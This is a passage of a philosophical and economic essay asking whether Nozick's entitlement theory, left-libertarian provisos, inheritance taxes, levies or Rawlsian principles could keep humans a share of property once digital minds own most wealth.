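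Some owners wanted to keep the restrictions. Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo of the Coeur d'Alene tribe refused their fee patents and wouldn't pay the tax, because the government had promised to hold their land in trust for 25 years. In 1923 a federal appeals court agreed that their refusal had kept full title from passing to them. Nozick's theory seems to support them. If an owner has a right to protection from taxes and sale, the government may not cancel that right merely because it thinks she would be better off with a different kind of title.

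### Restrictions by law and by agreement

Nozick holds that people may contract into restrictions that a government may not impose on them. Suppose 999 families in the valley want to ban sales to digital minds and one family wants to sell. A law would bind all 1,000 families, but a contract would bind only the 999 that signed it, and Nozick allows only the contract. The last family's sale costs each neighbour $50, but for Nozick that doesn't give the neighbours a right to a say in it, just as Toscanini's musicians had no right to a say in his retirement. The same objection applies to Korinek's human "reservation" if it depends on a legal ban on selling.

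Families could restrict their own right to sell land by putting it in a trust, which a trustee manages for the beneficiaries on terms the original owner sets. They could also sign a covenant, a promise attached to the land that binds later owners and that neighbours can enforce. Or they could give the land to a community land trust, a non-profit that keeps the land and leases sites to households, who can sell their houses but not the land.

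### Could voluntary trusts cover enough land?

The families in the valley have the same problem with signing a covenant as they had with selling, because each would like the others to sign while it stays free to sell. One solution is a covenant that takes effect only if all 1,000 families sign. A family then gives up nothing by signing unless everyone else signs too, and in that case it ends up $30,000 better off than if everyone sold. But any one family can block the covenant by refusing to sign.

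The covenant could instead take effect once 900 families have signed. If the other 100 then sell, the signers lose $5,000 each while each seller gains $15,000. Every family does better than if all 1,000 had sold, but each would rather be one of the 100 sellers. The sellers might gain even more, because putting land into trust leaves less for digital minds to buy, and they may pay more for what remains.

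Trusts might still protect a useful amount of land without covering all of it. In the 99-to-1 example, land is 20 per cent of all wealth, so humans who had put half the land in lasting trusts would still own at least 10 per cent of all property, if we value trust land at the same price as other land. Trust land might sell for much less if only humans were allowed to buy it, but they could still live on it and grow food there.

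The main weakness of voluntary trusts is that they would mostly protect families who could already afford not to sell. People who own no land can't put any in trust, and neither can owners who need the money from selling. If the bookkeeper had put her field in a trust, she would have kept its income of $3,000 a year but lost her flat ten years earlier.

### Later generations and high offers

A trust that forbids sale also restricts people who never agreed to it, but this isn't much of a problem under the entitlement theory. A woman may leave her son her farm but not the right to sell it, and he loses nothing, because he never had that right.

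Existing law makes lasting limits on sale hard to maintain. Courts in England and the United States generally refuse to enforce a permanent ban on selling land that someone owns outright. The traditional rule against perpetuities also limited how long people could control their property after death, though many American states have relaxed or abolished it. In England, adult beneficiaries who together own the whole interest in a trust can usually agree to end it and take the property. Owners who wanted to keep their land in human hands for a thousand years would probably need different laws, which a state like the one Nozick describes could have good reason to pass.

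High offers are a harder problem. Suppose all 1,000 families have signed a covenant that they can cancel only by unanimous agreement. If a buyer offers each family $20,000 more than the plot is worth to them, they will refuse, because each would end up $30,000 worse off if everyone sold. But if the buyer offers $60,000 more, each family would end up $10,000 better off even if everyone sold, so they have reason to cancel the covenant. The covenant gets the families a better price and stops them from selling at a loss, but it won't keep the land in human hands if digital minds are rich enough to make such offers.

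A trust could avoid this by giving nobody the power to cancel it, but somebody would still have to enforce its terms. If a court or legislature let 100 beneficiaries sell a $4.5 billion plot, each would get $45 million, so they would have a strong reason to ask for the rules to change. Trustees can also fail the beneficiaries. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, of the Blackfeet reservation, sued the US government on behalf of about 500,000 Native Americans, alleging that it hadn't fully paid them for leases on land it held in trust. According to the Native Lands Advocacy Project, the case was settled 14 years later for more than $3 billion.

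### What owners lose when they can't sell

Even a trust that works perfectly has costs. In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020) used satellite images to compare plots still in trust with plots that owners had become free to sell. They made these comparisons within two-mile squares, where the soil and terrain were nearly the same. The share of land under crops was about 4 percentage points lower on trust plots, and the share with buildings or other development was 0.2 percentage points lower. They estimate that full title would add $973 to $4,765 to the value of an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a 160-acre plot.

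They find evidence for three causes. Owners can't use the land as security for a bank loan, so they find it harder to pay for improvements. Farmers can't easily combine small plots into larger, more efficient farms. And when an owner dies without a will, the heirs share the whole plot, but none of them can sell or mortgage it to buy out the others. If every owner has three heirs, a plot that starts with one owner has 243 after five generations. The average trust plot now has 13 claimants. One 40-acre plot had 439 owners in 1987, and a third of them received less than five cents a year in rent.

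Some of these costs come from dividing ownership among heirs, so a community trust might avoid them by keeping the land under a single manager. Dippel and colleagues find that tribes use their land more than individuals use trust plots, but less than owners use land they can sell. They don't attribute this difference to the form of ownership, because the tribal land may differ in other ways.

Not selling could cost owners far more in the scenario, because digital minds would pay so much for land. Owners could recover most of that cost if the trust let them rent the land out. The man with the $4.5 billion plot could rent it to a digital mind for 4 per cent of its value, or $180 million, a year and still leave it to his children. But the digital mind would then be using the land, and his neighbours would be no better able to afford somewhere to live or grow food than if he had sold it. If the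 trust also barred him from renting to digital minds, the plot would remain available to humans, but he would give up $180 million a year.

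## Can a theory of entitlement guarantee humans a share?

The bookkeeper has nothing to put in a trust, and Nozick's proviso would probably get her only about $2,000 a year. Other philosophers with entitlement theories also judge holdings by their history and let owners sell what is theirs, but they give everyone a stronger claim to natural resources or put stricter conditions on private property. Some of these theories would help the bookkeeper a lot, but one that guarantees a share to humans as a group is much harder to find.

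### An equal claim to what nobody made

Left-libertarians believe that people fully own themselves, so nobody may take one of their kidneys or force them to work. But they deny that the first person to claim a piece of land may keep its full value. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka write in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* that land, water, air and minerals in their unimproved state belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. A farmer who drains a marsh owns the improvement but owes other people something for the marsh.

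Left-libertarians disagree about how large a share of natural resources each person is entitled to. On a view like Steiner's, anyone who claims a natural resource must pay everyone else an equal share of its market value. On a view like Otsuka's, people may take only as much as leaves everyone an equally valuable opportunity for a good life.

Either rule would help the bookkeeper if humans were the only claimants, but digital minds with the same rights would have the same claim, and they can multiply by copying themselves. With 10 billion humans and 10 trillion digital minds, equal shares per head would leave humans together with about 0.1 per cent of the value of natural resources. If those resources are 20 per cent of all wealth, as land is in the 99-to-1 example, that is about 0.02 per cent of the total. If the earth's land were divided equally by area, each claimant would get about 15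 square metres, which is the size of a bedroom and too little to grow a year's food.

Humans would lose this much without selling anything. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (Steiner and Vallentyne 2009) gives an example in which ten people share natural resources worth 90 units, so each has 9. Then 20 more people come into existence, though no one chose to create them. The fair share falls to 3, and the first ten must hand over the rest or pay for it. By the same reasoning, human landowners could owe digital minds 99.9 per cent of the unimproved value of their land. Under Nozick's theory, the landowners could keep all of it by refusing to sell.

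A rule like Otsuka's gives humans a larger share, because they need more than digital minds do to live equally well. If a human needs 120 times as much, the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, humans would get about 11 per cent of natural resources. That share would fall to about 1.2 per cent if the digital population grew tenfold.

It also matters whether people have equal claims over a lifetime or for each year they live. Steiner and Vallentyne leave this open but lean towards lifetimes, which would favour humans. With equal lifetime claims, a digital mind that lived for 8,000 years would get no more in total than a human who lived for 80. If claims were equal for each year instead, it would get 100 times as much.

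### Could humans avoid the dilution?

One reply is to limit the claims to people alive on a set date. If everyone alive on 1 January 2030 received a permanent share of natural resources, digital minds created later would have to buy theirs. But the argument for equal shares is that nobody made the land, and that applies equally to a mind that starts running in 2031. The cut-off would also exclude human children born later, who would depend on whatever their parents left them.

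Humans could also claim a share as a group. The philosopher Axel Gosseries has tentatively suggested that justice holds between whole generations, so each may use the same amount of natural resources, whatever its size. If humans and digital minds counted as two such groups, humans would be entitled to half the natural resources, however many digital minds there were. Steiner and Vallentyne reject the idea for generations because they think libertarian justice concerns individuals. The objection seems just as strong here. If there were a thousand digital minds for every human, each would have a thousandth of a human's claim merely because there were more minds of its kind.

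A better reply is Steiner and Vallentyne's own view that whoever intentionally creates a person must provide that person's share. Suppose two people each have a right to 30 of 60 units, and one of them creates a third adult. The other still has a right to 30, so the creator must give all 30 of his own to the newcomer. He can't demand part of his neighbour's share, just as he couldn't if he had used up his own.

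If companies and digital minds followed this rule, copying wouldn't dilute anybody else's claim. A creator who had no share left would have to buy one for each new mind, so humans would lose their natural resources only by selling them. The rule would also limit the digital population. If each of 10 billion humans started with an equal share, 10 trillion digital minds would need shares worth 1,000 times all natural resources, or 200 times all wealth, so nobody could create that many without breaking the rule.

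A firm could break this rule, though, by putting $1,000 into a new company, having it create a million minds and letting it go bankrupt. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that the new minds would keep their rights, and that everyone else must provide the shares if nobody can make the creators do so. That would bring back the dilution. To prevent this, a government could require a deposit before each copy starts running. Nozick's chapter on risk might support such a requirement, since unfunded copies endanger other people's holdings. But the same reasoning would apply to human parents, and few people would accept a law that forbade the poor to have children.

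Even an undiluted share could run out. Steiner and Vallentyne describe it as an initial share, so a person who uses hers up has no claim to another. If only natural resources count, their theory doesn't restrict sales or gifts either. The bookkeeper might have received a share at eighteen, sold it to pay her rent and ended up where she is now.

Deaths could make the human share fall faster. Steiner and Vallentyne think dead people have no rights, so whatever people still own when they die returns to the common pool, and 99.9 per cent of the claimants to that pool would be digital minds. Most families could avoid this by making gifts during life that take effect at death.

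### Enough to live on, or a chance to earn it

A guaranteed minimum wouldn't automatically shrink as the number of claimants grew. The philosopher Fabian Wendt defends one in Reason's *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*. He justifies private property on the grounds that people pursue projects, such as raising a family or running a shop, and nearly all projects require things they can count on keeping. But people with nothing can't pursue projects, so he thinks a system of private property is justified only if it enables everyone to have enough, whether through trade, gifts or perhaps a basic income.

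If a human needs $20,000 a year to live and pursue some projects, the bookkeeper would get $20,000 even though she had sold her field. That is ten times what Nozick's proviso would probably give her. But *Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough* (2024) argues that Wendt's appeal to projects is incompatible with stopping at a sufficient amount. That seems fair, because someone with twice as much money can usually pursue more projects. *The tenuous foundations of the sufficiency proviso* finds several weaknesses in Wendt's argument and concludes that it fails as it stands.

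Wendt also requires the system to provide enough for everyone only if it can do so without undermining the point of private property. Copying digital minds could trigger this exception. If nobody could support themselves, supporting 10 billion humans at $20,000 each would cost $200 trillion a year, and supporting 10 trillion digital minds at $1,000 each would cost 50 times as much. A rich economy might be able to support all the humans but not all the digital minds, and the proviso doesn't specify who should receive less than enough.

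Eric Mack's proviso protects people's opportunities instead of guaranteeing them an income. In *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995), Mack argues that a person's rights over herself include some ability to use her talents on the world around her, and that nobody may use property to disable that ability. In *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso* (2021), Rodgers gives the example of Adam, who uses a magic wand he owns to remove every object that Zelda is about to use, making her talents useless without ever touching her.

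Mack says that many separate owners can violate the proviso together, so it might apply to landowners who collectively leave the bookkeeper nowhere to work. But he thinks the proviso is fairly easy to satisfy. In a market, a person's job opportunities must not be "strikingly narrower" than a supporter of markets would predict for someone with her talents. An academic who can't find a post, for example, has to look for other work.

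It is unclear what supporters of markets would predict for a human bookkeeper when digital minds do everything for less. If they would predict a job cooking meals for 40 cents a day, her prospects match the prediction, and she could starve without anyone violating the proviso. If Mack means the plentiful openings that supporters of markets usually promise, the bookkeeper has a claim, presumably to a better job offer.

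Rodgers thinks we can't tell whether anybody has disabled a person's powers without asking what that person could do in a natural world without property. He imagines Eve alone on a frozen planet. Advanced newcomers land in spaceships they built themselves, set up a market and refuse to hire her. In his view they don't violate the proviso, because she would have been just as helpless without them. But in the bookkeeper's case, digital minds have fenced off land that she could have farmed. On Rodgers's version, she might be entitled to use some land or to something equally good, which would probably leave her close to the $2,000 from Nozick's proviso.

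*The self-ownership proviso* (2018) argues that self-ownership can't support Mack's limit on property at all. Morozov (2024) argues in *Right-libertarianism and luck sufficientarianism* that another of Mack's ideas, a "catastrophe clause", offers more generous protection and supports a basic income. The income would protect everyone from destitution, including people who had brought it on themselves, so the bookkeeper would qualify even if she had spent her $300,000 foolishly.

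*A Minimalist Theory of Appropriation* (2022) changes the principle of acquisition itself. Locke argued that a man who gathers acorns may make them his own without asking everybody's permission, since otherwise he would starve. The paper argues that this justifies taking only what people need to live, a level it places between bare survival and a sufficient life. People may pass things on only if the final user also needs them to live. The paper calls this the "subsistence entitlement theory".

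Under this theory, a digital mind with plenty of hardware couldn't acquire the bookkeeper's field even if she wanted to sell it. But most human titles would be invalid too, because people originally claimed most resources for other purposes, and one illegitimate step invalidates all the later ones. The paper suggests heavy taxes on wealth and income from capital, with a generous dividend for everyone, instead of cancelling every title. The bookkeeper would receive the dividend, but presumably so would 10 trillion digital minds, and if the payments were equal, humans would get 0.1 per cent of the money.

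### Are these patterns under another name?

Nozick could object that some of these theories are patterned principles. One test is what the bookkeeper would be owed if everyone had what the theory requires and she then freely spent everything she had. According to Steiner and Vallentyne, nobody would owe her anything, so their theory is historical even though it starts from equality. Mack's proviso would entitle her to opportunities but no particular holdings. Wendt's would again entitle her to enough to live on. He presents this as a condition on having private property, but it still requires a minimum level, which makes it patterned.

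Otsuka's view is harder to classify because it builds equality into the rule for claiming resources, which in effect makes a pattern part of the principle of acquisition. Otsuka argues that this rules out the conflict described in *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements*, in which everyone is entitled to what they hold but some people are worse off through bad luck alone.

None of these theories gives humans a claim merely for being human, as a rule that reserved a share for them would.

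### If the first holdings came from injustice

So far the scenario has left out past injustice. Suppose instead that a company steals $1 million and gives it to a digital mind, which invests it honestly. Under Nozick's principles, no number of honest trades would turn the stolen million into a just holding.

A more realistic complaint is that AI companies trained models on people's work without permission, for which writers and artists have sued them. Whether this was unjust under the entitlement theory depends on what the writers and artists own. Breaking into a private archive would be theft, and using a text in a way that a contract forbids would be a breach. But someone who reads a public web page takes nothing from its author, unless the author has a right to control copying. Nozick accepts time-limited patents, so he could probably accept such a right too, but his principles don't determine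 how far it would extend.

Even a clear wrong might justify only a modest payment. *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements* interprets Nozick's principle of rectification as giving people what they would have held if nobody had ever violated anyone's rights. Suppose a company should have paid a novelist $100 for using her book. At the 4 per cent growth of human wealth in the 99-to-1 example, her heirs would have about $45,000 more after 153 years. If the company gave the $100 to a digital mind instead, and the money grew at 10 per cent, the digital mind would have about $440 million more. On this interpretation, the heirs can claim only the $45,000, though some people may think they deserve part of the profit.

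The wrong also probably wouldn't affect what a digital mind earned later. A surgeon who learned from stolen textbooks may owe something for the books, but she is still entitled to her fees. A digital mind didn't choose its training data, so the debt seems to fall on the company that trained it and on any money the company passed on.

Nobody could trace millions of such debts one by one. At the end of his chapter on distributive justice, Nozick suggests that a patterned principle might roughly rectify past injustice. If injustice usually leaves its victims worse off, and the worst-off are the most likely to be victims or their descendants, a society might approximate what it owes by making its worst-off group as well off as possible. He warns that this particular rule may be implausible. But he says that without a full account of rectification for a given society, nobody can use his theory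 to condemn a scheme of transfer payments in it, unless past injustice clearly couldn't justify the scheme. This is a large concession, because such a justification would be hard to rule out in an economy built on disputed data and on land with a violent history.

However, the rule would be a poor way to repay people for their data. The most useful training data probably came from people who wrote many books, articles or computer programs, and many of them are well off. The retired driver may never have published anything. The worst-off group could also be digital minds, especially if companies had forced them to work without pay, and the rule would then favour them over humans. Rectification also would not guarantee humans a lasting share. Nozick thinks great injustices might make a more extensive state necessary "in the short run", but once that state had paid the debts, the human share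 could start falling again.

### Wealth that people inherit and pass on

Salsman reports that Nozick later amended his comparison of taxation to forced labour and came to endorse inheritance taxes. Bruenig (2013), in *The late Nozick warmed up to coercive violence*, describes the proposal in Nozick's 1989 book *The Examined Life*, under which people could leave their heirs the wealth they had added to their own inheritance, but not the amount they had inherited. If a man inherited $5,000 and died with $8,000, the state would take $5,000 and his daughter would get $3,000.

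Nozick's first reason is that wealth people create carries something of their identity, and this connection breaks when an heir passes the wealth on again. His second is that the continuing inequalities of wealth and position seem unfair to him. Fleischer (2025) recommends a similar system for the United States, called a Rignano tax, which would tax old money more heavily than new.

The tax would break up human dynasties but would never apply to an owner that doesn't die. A digital mind that earned $8,000 in 2040 could still own that money, and all the returns on it, in 3000. In the 99-to-1 example, human fortunes grow about 3.3-fold in 30 years. If they passed to new heirs every 30 years, the tax would take about 30 per cent of each inherited fortune each time, while digital minds that kept their own earnings would pay nothing. If the government spent the revenue instead of giving it to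 people who saved it, humans and digital minds would own equal shares after about 64 years instead of 77.

A government could treat long-lived owners as though they died every 80 years. Nozick's complaint about lasting inequality would apply here, but his point about identity wouldn't, because a digital mind that earned its own fortune has kept its connection to it. If the digital mind left everything to an exact copy, the tax would depend on whether the copy was a new person. A new person would inherit the original's earnings tax-free, and the tax would be due only when the copy died and passed them on. If the copy was the same person, there would be no inheritance to tax.

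## Would patterned principles prevent the loss, and at what cost?

An inheritance tax slows the fall in the human share, but a patterned principle can forbid it. If justice requires humans to own at least half of all property, the state must move property to them whenever they own less. Other patterns guarantee each person an income, or make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Nozick's theory rules out taxing people to enforce any of these. People who reject his theory still need to know whether the patterns would prevent the loss, and how much they would take from digital minds.

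### Two kinds of minimum income

The simplest pattern is a minimum income that always buys the same quantity of ordinary goods. This might be $20,000 a year in today's prices, of which $4,000 pays the rent on a $100,000 plot. In the 99-to-1 example, land is always a fifth of all wealth, so its price rises as fast as total wealth. After about 38 years, when humans still own 91 per cent of all property, the price has risen fivefold and the rent on the plot takes the whole $20,000.

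This kind of minimum can therefore fail people without land long before digital minds own most things. Someone who could live on a twentieth of the plot, perhaps in a block of flats, would last longer, but after about 88 years the rent would take everything from her too. Korinek notes that technology may reduce the income people need to subsist, but a fixed sum can't keep up for ever with a price that keeps rising.

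A minimum indexed to the prices of land and energy avoids this problem. It pays the going rent on the plot plus enough for everything else. After 153 years the rent is $180 million a year, but total wealth has grown by the same factor as the rent. If all humans together need a tenth of the land, measured by value, they need land worth 2 per cent of all wealth. At a rent of 4 per cent, the state must raise 0.08 per cent of all wealth each year to pay for it. That fraction doesn't rise unless land becomes a larger share of total wealth.

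The indexed minimum prevents dispossession but doesn't stop the human share of property from falling. People spend the payments on rent and food, so they own no more at the end of the year than at the beginning. If the state taxes everyone's wealth at the same rate, the gap between the two growth rates stays at 6 percentage points, and the human share falls to 1 per cent as quickly as before.

### The price of holding a share

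To stop relative decline, the state could fix the human share at some fraction h. Suppose it does this with a yearly levy at rate t on digital minds' wealth, and humans add the proceeds to their own wealth. For each unit that humans own, digital minds own (1 − h)/h units. The levy therefore lowers digital minds' growth rate by t and raises humans' growth rate by t(1 − h)/h. The share stays constant if these two changes together close the gap between the growth rates, g:

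t + t(1 − h)/h = g

The left side simplifies to t/h, so

t = g × h

If g is 6 per cent and h is one half, the levy is 3 per cent a year. Growth in digital minds' property then falls from 10 per cent to 7, and growth in humans' property rises from 4 per cent to 7. Holding the human share at 10 per cent requires a levy of only 0.6 per cent, and both groups' property grows at 9.4 per cent. Holding it at the original 99 per cent requires a levy of 5.94 per cent, and both groups' property grows at 4.06 per cent, hardly faster than humans' property would have grown without the levy.

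In the example, a levy that keeps the human share at half begins after 77 years, when the two groups own equal amounts. By year 153 each group owns about 450,000 units, which is ten times what humans would have owned without the levy and a tenth of what digital minds would have owned. Total wealth is a fifth of what it would have been, because the levy moves wealth from digital minds, who reinvest more, to humans, who spend more.

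A smaller protected share can eventually leave humans richer. If the law protects only 10 per cent, the levy begins after about 113 years, and by year 153 humans own about 390,000 units. From about year 159 they own more than they would with a half share. But 10 per cent of all wealth would buy only half the land, while half of all wealth would buy all of it two and a half times over.

This assumes that humans save everything they receive. If they spend it all, the levy alone must cut digital minds' growth to 4 per cent, so it must be 6 per cent whatever share the law protects. If they save half of it, a levy of 4 per cent keeps their share at half.

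A fixed share also doesn't protect any particular person. The bookkeeper could starve while a few thousand families own the entire human half. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest that people should hold at least 10 per cent, "with a broad distribution".

### The difference principle

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a pattern called the difference principle, which requires the economic system that gives the worst-off group the best lifetime prospects of income and wealth. It sets neither a minimum nor a fixed share.

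Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains how this picks out a tax rate. When taxes are so high that everyone ends up equal, people have little reason to train or work hard, and there isn't much to share. As the rate falls, production rises and at first everybody gains. Below a certain rate, the better-off continue to gain while the worst-off lose. The following figures are invented, and the two groups are the same size:

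| Tax rate | Worst-off group | Better-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 30% | 25 | 95 | 60 |
| 5% | 5 | 105 | 55 |

The difference principle requires the 50 per cent rate. Rawls thought its most serious rival was a principle that maximises the average as long as nobody falls below a floor. With a floor of 20, that principle requires the 30 per cent rate.

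Rawls argued that the better-off should agree to stop cutting the rate at 50 per cent, because any further cut benefits them at the expense of people who have less. Otsuka objects that this argument works only if we start from equality and lower the rate step by step. If we instead compare each rate directly with equality, both groups do better at either 50 or 30 per cent, so mutual benefit is no reason to prefer one rate to the other. Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but on the ground that it matters whether particular people are worse off than they could have been.

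The choice between a principle with a floor and the difference principle could matter a great deal to humans if digital minds are better off. The principle with a floor would guarantee humans the floor but let almost all further growth go to digital minds. The difference principle would require giving the worst-off humans more whenever some policy could do so.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the best levy for a similar case. In their model, an AI entity owns all capital and spends part of its output on its own goals. Each year the government, which gives no weight to the AI's welfare, takes a fixed fraction of the rest and gives it to humans, who spend it. A higher rate gives humans more now but leaves less capital to tax later. Under the simplest assumptions, the best rate equals the rate at which humans discount the future, which Korinek and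 Lockwood put at about 4 per cent. The best rate can be higher if people are less willing to put off consumption and capital is very productive, and in one of their examples it is 11 per cent.

In the 99-to-1 example, a 4 per cent levy on digital minds would reduce their growth to 6 per cent. If humans spent the proceeds, digital minds' growth would still be 2 points above humans', so the human share would keep falling. The levy that is best for humans' consumption needn't preserve their share, and the difference principle permits any decline in that share, however large, that leaves the worst-off humans with more.

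With only humans receiving the payments, the four patterns compare as follows:

| Pattern | Human share after 153 years | Can someone without land still rent a home? | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum income in ordinary goods | 1% | Not after about 38 years | A shrinking fraction of all wealth |
| Minimum indexed to land and energy | 1% | Yes | 0.08% of all wealth, for land alone |
| Human share fixed at 10% | 10% | Only if humans spread it widely | 0.6% of digital minds' wealth |
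| Difference principle | Whatever is best for the worst-off humans | Yes, if the economy can provide it | About 4% of AI-owned capital in Korinek and Lockwood's simplest case |

### Who counts?

These results change greatly if digital minds can also claim payments. Suppose the state has $200 trillion a year, enough to pay 10 billion humans $20,000 each. If 10 trillion digital minds have an equal claim, each human or digital mind gets about $20.

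Shulman and Bostrom warn that an equal basic income would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Spending the money where it does the most good would be no better for humans. If $1,000 keeps a digital mind alive for a year but a human for only 18 days, the state would support 200 billion digital minds and no humans.

Paying people according to need seems fairer. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates unfairly against those who aren't disabled. A state could similarly pay a human $20,000 and a digital mind $1,000 because each needs that much to live. This is a good reply to the charge of discrimination, but $200 trillion would still cover only about 2 per cent of each claimant's needs.

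The difference principle also fails to protect humans if digital minds are the worst-off group. That could easily happen, because Rawls measures how well off people are partly by income. By income, a human with $15,000 who needs $20,000 to survive is better off than a digital mind living comfortably on $2,000.

Guaranteeing each individual a fixed share can also exhaust what is available. Bostrom and Shulman suggest one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe as another possible minimum for everybody. Ten billion humans would together receive 0.001 per cent of those resources. But if "everybody" includes digital minds, a quadrillion of them would have a claim to the whole amount.

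Some patterned principles could move more property to digital minds than trade would. Dividing all wealth equally among 10 billion humans and 10 trillion digital minds would immediately reduce the human share to 0.1 per cent. In the 99-to-1 example, trade and saving take about 192 years to bring it that low. Maximising total welfare could leave humans with nothing.

A pattern therefore protects humans only if it counts only humans, or if it sets a threshold that copying can't dilute. Limits on copying would help maintain such a threshold. Bostrom and Shulman think any universal safety net would require these limits in the short run as well as in the very long run.

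### Nearly everything to digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans and digital minds could both do extremely well if neither side insisted on having everything. They compare three policies:

- A: humans get 100 per cent of resources.
- B: super-beneficiaries get 100 per cent.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans (A), all to digital minds that gain far more welfare from resources than humans do (B), or 99.99 per cent to those digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans (C). For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, they think C may be more than 90 per cent as good as A, because digital minds could create so much wealth that even a ten-thousandth of it would be enormous. They would therefore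 accept a lower chance of both A and B in exchange for a higher chance of C.

The 99.99 per cent figure follows from simple arithmetic if welfare rises in proportion to resources, but the 90 per cent figure is a guess. *Questions about and Objections* notes that Shulman and Bostrom don't spell out an argument for it. Presumably they think more resources make little difference to people who are already very rich. But in an earlier paper Bostrom suggested that future technology might give humans new ways to live much better lives that require a lot of resources. In that case, humans would lose more by having only a small share.

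It also matters which resources make up the 0.01 per cent. In the 99-to-1 example, 0.01 per cent of all wealth after 153 years is about 450 units, more than four times what humans owned at the start. Yet it would buy only 0.05 per cent of the land, or about 7 square metres for each of 10 billion people. But the earth makes up only about 0.0003 per cent of the solar system's mass, so a share much smaller than 0.01 per cent of the solar system would be plenty if humans could take it as the planet they live on. Policy C seems attractive if most resources are in space and humans keep the ones they need, but it could be a disaster if they had to buy those resources on the open market.

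### Could anything justify a share for humans?

A law that reserves property for humans because they are human may look like a law that reserves it for one race. Shulman and Bostrom raise this worry and propose testing such laws against a principle of non-discrimination. Under this principle, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

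Suppose the bookkeeper has her brain scanned and continues as an upload with the same memories and experiences. If she loses her part of the human share only because she now runs on a computer, the law seems to treat her worse for no good reason. But equal status needn't mean equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman point out that we might give a scarce medical treatment to a younger patient who would benefit more, without thinking that the older patient matters less.

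Need can justify a higher minimum for humans, as with disability benefits. It is harder to see how need could justify a fixed share of all wealth, because humans don't need more land or food whenever digital minds get richer.

States already do far more for their own citizens than for poorer foreigners, and a community of humans might also claim that closer ties entitle it to favor its own members. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this wouldn't exclude digital minds who worked as people's advisers or assistants. Someone might have closer ties to them than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

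A rule about copying could protect humans without mentioning them. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. We would probably restrict how often they did it, since otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt the welfare system. If humans could duplicate themselves, we might make them share their votes with their duplicates. Rules we would accept for humans who could reproduce this easily may also be acceptable for digital minds.

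The same idea could apply to income. Suppose there are 10 billion humans and 1 billion original digital minds, each of which makes 10,000 copies. Humans would receive about 0.1 per cent of the payments if every copy had a full claim, but about 91 per cent if each original had to divide its claim among its copies. One objection is that the copies didn't choose to exist. If a full claim were $20,000 a year, each copy would get about $2, so the rule would be cruel unless the creators had to support their copies in some other way.

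A reserved share for humans is probably best justified as a compromise. People disagree about how much weight to give humans and digital minds, and each side could suffer terribly if the other took everything. A small human share reduces that risk and takes little from digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the white rhino and the British royal family. This justification doesn't require humans to matter more than digital minds, but it leaves the size of the share open.

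Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds who want to uphold such an arrangement. They recognise that many people would object to parents who genetically engineered children to have particular loyalties. They reply that the designer of a digital mind has to give it some preferences, so there may be no neutral option. That seems a reasonable defence of giving it goodwill towards humans, but a weaker defence of making it accept whatever humans choose to take.

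### Who should control the money?

Once a state has raised the money, it has to decide what to give people. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital.

Universal basic income pays everybody cash. It gives people the least control of the three policies, because they can influence the companies that produce the wealth only by voting for governments that tax and regulate those companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and distributes the dividends. It can vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares to individuals, who vote and collect the dividends themselves.

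Cash is the easiest of the three to lose. Trammell and Ho mention that a government might forbid people from borrowing against future payments, as US law already does with social security, so that nobody could trade a lifetime's income for a lump sum. Basic capital needs a similar limit on selling shares, which would make the shares partly inalienable, like land in a trust.

These choices affect the size of the levy. Holding the human share at one half would require an annual levy of 6 per cent of digital minds' wealth if people received cash and spent it, but 3 per cent if they received shares, kept them and spent only the usual part of the returns. Basic capital without resale limits would require a rate somewhere between the two.

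Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons to give people shares instead of cash, which they could use to buy shares if they wanted. People who are used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership might give a few owners dangerous political power, so one person's decision to hold shares could also protect others. A large fund may be able to invest more cheaply, or buy into private companies that small savers can't reach. Trammell expects more and more of the best returns to go to investors in private companies.

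The case for giving people control is that a state might stop paying them once it no longer needed their work. Trammell and Ho don't think this is inevitable, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose work the market hardly values. They also describe an extreme version of basic capital for people who want a stronger guarantee, in which each citizen could switch off some piece of equipment, much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. This would be far more troubling if a digital mind ran on that equipment, because switching it off could suspend or kill somebody.

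### Where the money could come from

Trammell and Ho set aside the question of how to raise the money. Growiec and colleagues list proposals to tax wealth, capital income, robots, AI chips and tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. A tax on the tokens that consumers buy would fall on humans and miss what digital minds spend on their own projects. Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer to tax capital directly once AI systems use much of what the economy produces. They suggest building on the corporate income tax, which already applies to non-human legal entities. But the law would have to change, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which often leaves the ordinary return on capital almost untaxed.

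Any tax on capital could drive digital minds to a country without one. This may be why Trammell thinks the tax would need to be global, as well as highly progressive. He thinks that unless the rich become unusually generous, such a tax is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation.

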